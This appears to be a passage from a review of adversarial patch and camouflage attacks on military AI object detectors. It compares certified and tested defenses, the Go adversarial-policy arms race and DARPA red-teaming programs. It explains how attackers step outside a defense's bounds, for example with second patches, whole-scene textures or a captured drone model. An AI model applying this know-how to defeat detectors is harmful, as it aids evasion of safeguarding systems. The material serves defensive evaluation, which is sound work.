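ObjectSeeker's lines can also be too far apart for objects as small as cars in aerial images. On a tile of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, 30 lines are 33 pixels apart. At half a metre per pixel, a car is about 9 pixels long and 4 wide, so there is only about a one in three chance that any line crosses it. If none does, every mask hides either the whole car or none of it, so a mask that hides a patch on the roof also hides the car. ObjectSeeker therefore could not certify about two-thirds of cars against roof patches, however good the detector is. Lines two pixels apart would solve this, but they would require 2,045 detector runs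 per tile, and the detector would have to recognise a car from a fragment a few pixels wide.

Larger objects have better prospects. An airliner with a 36-metre wingspan is 72 pixels wide in the same image, so at least two lines cross it. In RAND's drone video, with the field of view assumed earlier, two or three vertical lines would cross a Jeep filmed lengthwise from 100 feet, but at most one would from 400 feet. Patches on the ground are also easier to defend against, because a mask can often cover the patch and leave the vehicle visible. This could help against the patches beside aircraft that Lian and colleagues found effective on newer detectors.

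### Certificates since 2025

Much of the recent progress has been on classifiers. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) chooses masks so that every possible patch position is covered a set number of times. It certified up to 13.4% more than PatchCleanser, an earlier masking defense, but leaves patches of unknown size to future work. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) guarantees a warning whenever a patch causes a harmful error on a certified image. It calls this "certified detection", here meaning detection of the attack, not of objects. *MRCert* (2026) addresses the problem a defender faces after deployment, which is certifying images that may already contain a patch.

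Another approach is formal verification, which calculates the range of outputs a network can produce when every pixel may change by a small amount. *VerifIoU* (2024) applies it to a detector that draws one box around a runway, and leaves YOLO models and the removal of duplicate boxes to future work. *LipSSD* (2026) describes a later runway detector, based on YOLOv2 and certified on images of 128 by 128 pixels, and concludes that such methods don't yet work for large detectors. Runway images resemble aerial surveillance images more than everyday photographs do, but these proofs cover faint changes to the whole image, not patches.

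### The attacker's next move

A certificate holds against every attack within its bounds. An attacker limited to one small patch cannot hide an object certified by ObjectSeeker, even with full knowledge of the defense and years of computation. No test of NutNet or PAD can support such a claim, although both do better against known attacks. When Zheng and colleagues attacked YOLOv3 by putting one ordinary patch on people, AP was 69 with ObjectSeeker, 87 with NutNet and PAD, and 32 with no defense.

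But the bounds are public, so an attacker can look for something they don't cover. *Adversarial Background* (Onoda, Tsuruoka and colleagues) covers the whole scene with a computed texture instead of one patch. In simulation, the share of people detected fell by 43 percentage points on an undefended detector and by 35 with ObjectSeeker. The proof still holds, since it never covered such a texture, but the result shows that little protection may remain outside the bounds.

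The certificate is still useful if the attacker's alternatives are expensive or conspicuous. A full paint job takes more work than a sheet on the roof, and a texture over an entire airfield is hard to overlook. But a second printed sheet costs almost nothing. To cover both sheets with the same 120 masks, ObjectSeeker would have to try every pair of masks, which raises detector runs per image from 121 to more than 7,000.

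## What the cases share and what kind of guarantee survives

The evidence for most of the defenses described so far comes from tests rather than proofs, and a test result depends on what the attacker knew, where the test took place, and whether the attacker or the defender adapted last. The table compares the main cases on these points.

| Case | What the attacker knew | Setting | Last move | Size of effect | Did the defense face an adaptive attack? |
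|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TNO's aircraft patches | The whole detector | Edited satellite images | Attacker | AP fell from 100 to 5.6 (52.3 with noise) | No defense |
| Roof patches by Du and colleagues | The whole detector | Printed, filmed from 40 and 60 metres | Attacker | Cars' scores fell by 25% to 80% | No defense |
| RAND's Jeep | The whole detector | Printed, filmed from up to 122 metres | Attacker | Almost none, and none above about 30 metres | No defense |
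| R-PGA's vehicle paint | The whole detector | Toy car at 20 to 50 centimetres | Attacker | AP fell from 0.91 to 0.28 | No defense |
| ARMOR, edited images | Detector and defense | Edited images of a street | Attacker | Patched cars scored 0.62, or 0.48 in a stronger attack | Yes |
| ARMOR, printed patches | The undefended detector | Car roofs | Defender | Patched cars scored 0.75 | No |
| Cold packs by Hu and colleagues | The detector's scores | Edited thermal images from ground level | Attacker | Success fell from 86% to 28% after retraining, then rose to 37% with a new pattern | Yes |
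| RAND's radar reflectors | Nothing | Simulated radar images | Defender | mAP fell from 57 to 32, then recovered to 56 | No |
| NutNet | Detector and defense | Edited photographs of people | Attacker | AP on YOLOv3 fell from 83.7 to 76.9 | Yes, but a weak one |
| ObjectSeeker | Anything | Road photographs, one small patch | Neither, within the bounds | Certificates for 10% of objects with a patch on them | The proof covers all of them |
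| Striped trucks | Unknown | Battlefield | Unknown | No published measurement | Unknown |
| Inflatable dummies | Probably nothing | Battlefield | Unknown | Individual strikes only | Unknown |

Four of the twelve rows include no defense, so the attacker moved last by default. In the two rows where the defender moved last, the defense looks successful, but nobody tested how an attacker would respond.

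Three rows include an adaptive attack, and all three used edited images. No one in these cases printed a pattern computed against a defended detector and filmed it from above. The evidence that a defense works against real camouflage therefore comes from attacks that did not take the defense into account.

The effect sizes can't be ranked against each other, because AP, mean score and success rate measure different things. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks and defenses, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) write that results across the field are routinely incomparable because researchers start from different assumptions and use different methods.

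The cases also differed widely in how much performance retraining recovered. It restored nearly all of the radar detector's performance and most of the thermal detector's, but it could restore none against a dummy that produces the same image as a real tank.

### How long a new pattern works

A defender can only retrain after someone has noticed the attack. Zhang and colleagues at RAND compare the situation to electronic warfare in the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's radios and radars. Success depended on how quickly a side recognised that a device no longer worked, withdrew it and issued a new one. They estimate how long the same steps would take for an AI system:

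| Step | RAND's estimate |
|---|---|
| Noticing the attack | Highly variable, depending on luck, spot checks or statistical alerts |
| Devising a response | Days to weeks |
| Updating the software | Hours |
| Training personnel | Weeks |

These estimates fit into a simple model. Let *D* be the number of days the defender needs to notice a new pattern, collect images, retrain the detector and install the update. Let *R* be the number of days the attacker then needs to realise that the pattern has stopped working, find another and apply it. If every new pattern works fully until the update arrives, the defender is exposed for this share of the time:

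*D* / (*D* + *R*)

The next table applies the formula to three invented cases. The times for retraining and updating lie within RAND's ranges.

| Case | Noticing | Retraining | Updating | Attacker's next pattern | Share of time exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes painted by eye | 7 days | 10 days | 6 hours | 4 days | 81% |
| Computed paint on aircraft | 2 days | 5 days | 6 hours | 30 days | 19% |
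| The same paint, noticed late | 60 days | 5 days | 6 hours | 30 days | 69% |

In the first case, the attacker can repaint faster than the defender can retrain, and the detector fails most of the time. In the other two, retraining is much faster, but it helps the defender only if someone notices the paint early. Shortening the software update from six hours to one would make almost no difference in any of the three cases.

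Operators are slow to notice a hiding attack because it leaves nothing on their screens. Suppose 20 camouflaged trucks a day appear in one image each, and the detector misses them all. If staff check a random 1% of the images in which the detector found nothing, they will come across a missed truck every five days on average, or every 50 days if they check 0.1%. A sudden fall in the number of reported trucks could alert them sooner, but it could also mean that there were fewer trucks.

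Software that flags unusual images might help. Bold stripes are probably easy to flag, because so few ordinary vehicles have them. But Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that reliable detection is impossible where unusual images overlap with ordinary ones, and work showing that recognising an adversarial example is as hard as classifying it correctly.

Decoys are different because they produce reports that someone will look at. Zhang and colleagues point out that these false reports give the defender images to retrain on immediately. The attacker has to weigh that against the time the decoys waste.

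The defender can also respond before a new model is ready. Once staff know that a pattern defeats the detector, they can stop relying on the detector for that kind of vehicle and check more of the images themselves. This takes more labour, but it ends the period of greatest exposure as soon as someone has noticed the pattern.

Speed matters to the attacker's budget as well. If a working pattern saves the attacker *b* dollars a day and a new one costs *c*, repainting pays only when

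*bD* > *c*

Suppose repainting a fleet of trucks costs $20,000, and the paint saves $2,000 worth of trucks a day. Each new pattern saves $34,000 if the defender needs 17 days to respond, so repainting is worth the cost. A defender who responds in seven days cuts the savings to $14,000, and the attacker would do better to stop. Zhang and colleagues make a similar argument about their football-field-sized patch, which nobody would keep repainting if the defender could detect each version within days.

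The model assumes that each new pattern works as well as the one before, as does the cycle of repainting and retraining that Humphreys of the Radionavigation Laboratory described. The cold-pack experiment suggests that the defender could do better than this. The second pattern succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 86% for the first. If every round reduced success by the same proportion, the third pattern would succeed about 16% of the time and the fourth about 7%. But two rounds can't establish such a trend, and the longest experiment of this kind, on programs that play the board game Go, did not end with such a decline.

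### Nine rounds of attack and defense in Go

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, and training it took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The opponent lost even to amateurs, but it exploited a situation that KataGo misjudged, in which KataGo's stones form a ring and the opponent captures them.

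*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses. The first, which KataGo's developer had already introduced, started a small share of the training games from positions with such rings. The defended program never lost to the original attacker, but when the researchers continued training that attacker against it, the attacker's win rate rose to 92%. This extra training took 8% as much computation as the defense, and the new strategy differed only slightly from the old one.

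For the second defense, they simulated an arms race. In each of nine rounds, they trained the program to beat the latest attacker and then trained an attacker to beat the improved program. The final program beat all the earlier attackers. They then trained a new attacker that had not played against any of the intermediate versions, using less than 5% of the computation used to train the program. This attacker won 81% of games, again by using a ring.

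The third defense replaced the type of neural network, in case the weakness came from the way the original type processes a board. A strong program trained with a transformer lost 78% of games to an adapted attacker.

These results fit the pattern in the table of cases. Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any fixed attack, just as RAND's team found it easy to retrain a radar detector on reflectors. But none of Tseng and colleagues' defenses also stopped the next attack. After nine rounds of training, the program had learned many kinds of ring but not the general idea, which a person can explain to a beginner.

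The arms race did make attacks harder. The new attacker won 81% of games when the program used 512 search steps per move, but only 4% when it used 4,096. Extra search helped much less against another attacker, the last in the sequence of nine, which still won 42% at 65,536 steps. A small drone has little computing power to spare for this kind of protection.

Go should have favoured the defender, because the program was far stronger than any human and the attacker could only make legal moves. Tseng and colleagues conclude that better average performance and simple defenses can't be relied on to make systems robust elsewhere. They still think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might work. Finding the attacks was the bottleneck in their arms race, taking 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

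For language models, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that adaptive attacks defeated most of the defenses they tested.

### Four kinds of robustness claim

A developer who calls a detector robust may be promising very different things. The table lists four such promises, from narrowest to broadest.

| Claim | What it promises | What can still defeat it |
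|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against known attacks | Attacks like those in the test will usually fail | A new pattern, or an old one adjusted to the defense |
| Accuracy against adaptive attacks | Testers who knew the defense could do no better than this | A more skilful or more patient attacker |
| Certificate within a threat model | No attack inside the stated bounds can succeed on certified inputs | Anything outside the bounds |
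| Property of the whole system | Some sensor, repeated look or person will find the vehicle in time | Anything that defeats several of them together |

Only the certificate comes with a proof. The claim about the whole system matters most to the user, but it is the hardest to test.

Testing a defense against known attacks can rule out bad defenses. A detector that fails against a patch from 2020 will not do better against a new one computed for it. But success against known attacks is little evidence that a defense will withstand new ones, as the defended KataGo's perfect record against its first attacker shows. Chattopadhyay and colleagues warn that defenses often work only against particular types of attack, and that no single mechanism covers them all.

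**Adaptive attacks.** Vassilev and colleagues say that researchers who propose a defense should also try to break it, but that this is difficult and slow, so many evaluations are less rigorous than they look. The robustness they measure is at best an upper limit. ARMOR's score fell further when its developers merely started their calculation from random colours, and a better attack might lower it again.

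A more informative claim would include the resources needed to break the defense. Tseng and colleagues do this by comparing the attacker's computation with the defender's. For camouflage, the resources could include test flights, days of work and paint. A commander could then judge whether an enemy would commit them.

Testers also need to try crude methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for fraudulent web pages. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without computing anything against the model. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks, some by people wearing masks or holding up pictures of someone else. A test limited to computed patterns would miss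 all these methods, as well as tires placed on a bomber.

Vassilev and colleagues name three approaches that have held up so far: adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification. The last two can provide proofs of robustness. All three have drawbacks, such as lower accuracy on ordinary inputs or heavy computation. Formal verification has a long history in aviation and cryptography, but it is expensive, so it has mostly been used where regulators require it. Provable defenses for detectors may end up limited to such uses too, since few developers would run ObjectSeeker's 121 detector passes per image unless they had to.

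Because of these tradeoffs, Vassilev and colleagues want researchers to report accuracy and robustness together. One method is clearly better than another if it does better on both measures, but not if it does better on one and worse on the other. ARMOR, for example, is not clearly better than ordinary fine-tuning, because it did better on patched toy cars but worse on unpatched ones.

A whole system can find a vehicle even if its main detector fails, as long as its other parts fail for different reasons. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 10% of vehicles. If their misses are independent, both miss the same vehicle only 1% of the time. If half of each sensor's misses have a common cause, such as a metal roof over the vehicle, and the rest are independent, both miss the same vehicle about 5.3% of the time. A developer who measures each sensor separately would not see this difference, because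 each still misses 10% of vehicles.

Combining the sensors in one network can also remove much of the benefit. Vassilev and colleagues report that models trained on several kinds of data are not automatically more robust, even when the data overlap. An attack on one kind of data can still mislead the whole model. Adversarial training may also require too much computation, because the number of combinations to train on grows with each added sensor.

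RAND proposes a cheaper form of redundancy for cameras. The defender would resize each image to several sizes, run a detector suited to each size and combine the results. Zhang and colleagues consider a patch extremely unlikely to work at every size. That is plausible for patches like theirs, which failed after small changes of scale. But an attacker who knew of the defense could account for all the sizes when computing a patch. RAND computed one patch to withstand changes of scale, but did not report testing it against this defense.

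A claim about a system also has to cover the version people use. Developers often quantize a model for small devices, which shrinks it by storing its weights with fewer digits. Vassilev and colleagues warn that a quantized model inherits the original's weaknesses and can gain new ones, because small errors grow. Tests on a full-sized detector in a laboratory may therefore overstate the robustness of the version on a drone.

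### From GARD to SABER

Two US military programs show the same shift from testing defenses to testing whole systems. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, launched the first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), because existing defenses protected only against specific, predefined attacks (DARPA, 2019). DARPA's program summary, *GARD*, adds that new attacks were becoming more effective against defenses while needing less knowledge of the model.

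GARD's practical results include tools for repeatable testing. DARPA (2021) describes a testbed called Armory, in which evaluators can change a scenario and run a defense against a range of attacks. Armory draws its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that the program helped develop further. Harper (2024) reported in *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* that DARPA was passing on GARD technology in March 2024 to help protect military AI. Shared tools make results easier to compare, which addresses one of the problems that Vassilev and colleagues raise, but they can't replace an attack designed for one particular defense.

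The second program, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is building a team to attack military systems under realistic conditions. DARPA's summary, *SABER*, states that nobody has demonstrated adversarial attacks in operational settings and that the risks to AI on the battlefield remain largely unknown. The striped trucks don't contradict this, because no one has published a measurement of their effect. In a news item on the program, DARPA says that most demonstrations took place in laboratories, where researchers control the data and can inspect the model. The table of cases shows the same imbalance toward laboratory work.

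SABER's plan covers about two years. According to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, the team spends four months planning and nine months testing uncrewed ground vehicles. It then repeats the tests with drones and finally writes down its methods. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the program, told the magazine that earlier work had focused too much on the model, because an enemy could also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors or the data links.

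According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), SABER covers models that classify or detect things, but not language models. It accepts tampering with the software around a model as a valid attack. RAND had excluded attackers inside the military's network, so SABER will test a wider range of threats.

The program can find weaknesses that laboratory tests miss, but its results will still be empirical. If the team fails to defeat a drone's detector in nine months, an enemy with more time might succeed. Vassilev and colleagues say more generally that testing raises the effort an attacker needs, and that organisations in high-stakes settings may also need other safeguards.

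### Whether the physical world favours the defender

Camouflage is probably harder for the attacker than the comparison with Go suggests. The researchers who attacked KataGo could run its network on any position and train over a huge number of games. An army can't submit pictures of its trucks to an enemy drone and see how the detector scores them.

Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods for fooling a classifier using only its outputs typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, which a computer can make in minutes. If each query required painting a truck and waiting for a drone to pass, 1,000 queries at ten a day would take 100 days. The attacker would also learn little from each pass, because there are many reasons a drone might not attack a truck. An army is therefore unlikely to find a precise pattern by trial and error against the enemy's own detector.

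Published attacks may also look more reliable than they are. Zhang and colleagues reproduced many of them but not all, and they suspect that researchers had picked their best examples. The patches that Zhang's team printed failed from the air, and so did the decals that Shrestha and colleagues printed. These failures support RAND's view that it is hard to hide from distant aircraft that carry several sensors.

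Secrecy offers the defender less certain protection. RAND recommends guarding a model's weights and training data as the first priority, although its experiment found that an attacker gained little from having them. A drone also carries its model over enemy territory, where it may come down intact. An enemy who recovers the model can query it as often as they like on their own computers, and only printing and painting the camouflage remains slow.

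The physical world also gives the attacker more options than Go, where every move comes from a short list. A truck's crew can use paint, nets, mud, tires, heaters or a dummy parked nearby, and can combine them. That variety makes it harder to write a threat model that covers what the enemy will do, which makes a certificate based on that model less useful.

The defender's physical advantages are smallest for a cheap drone in its final dive, which has no time for a second look.
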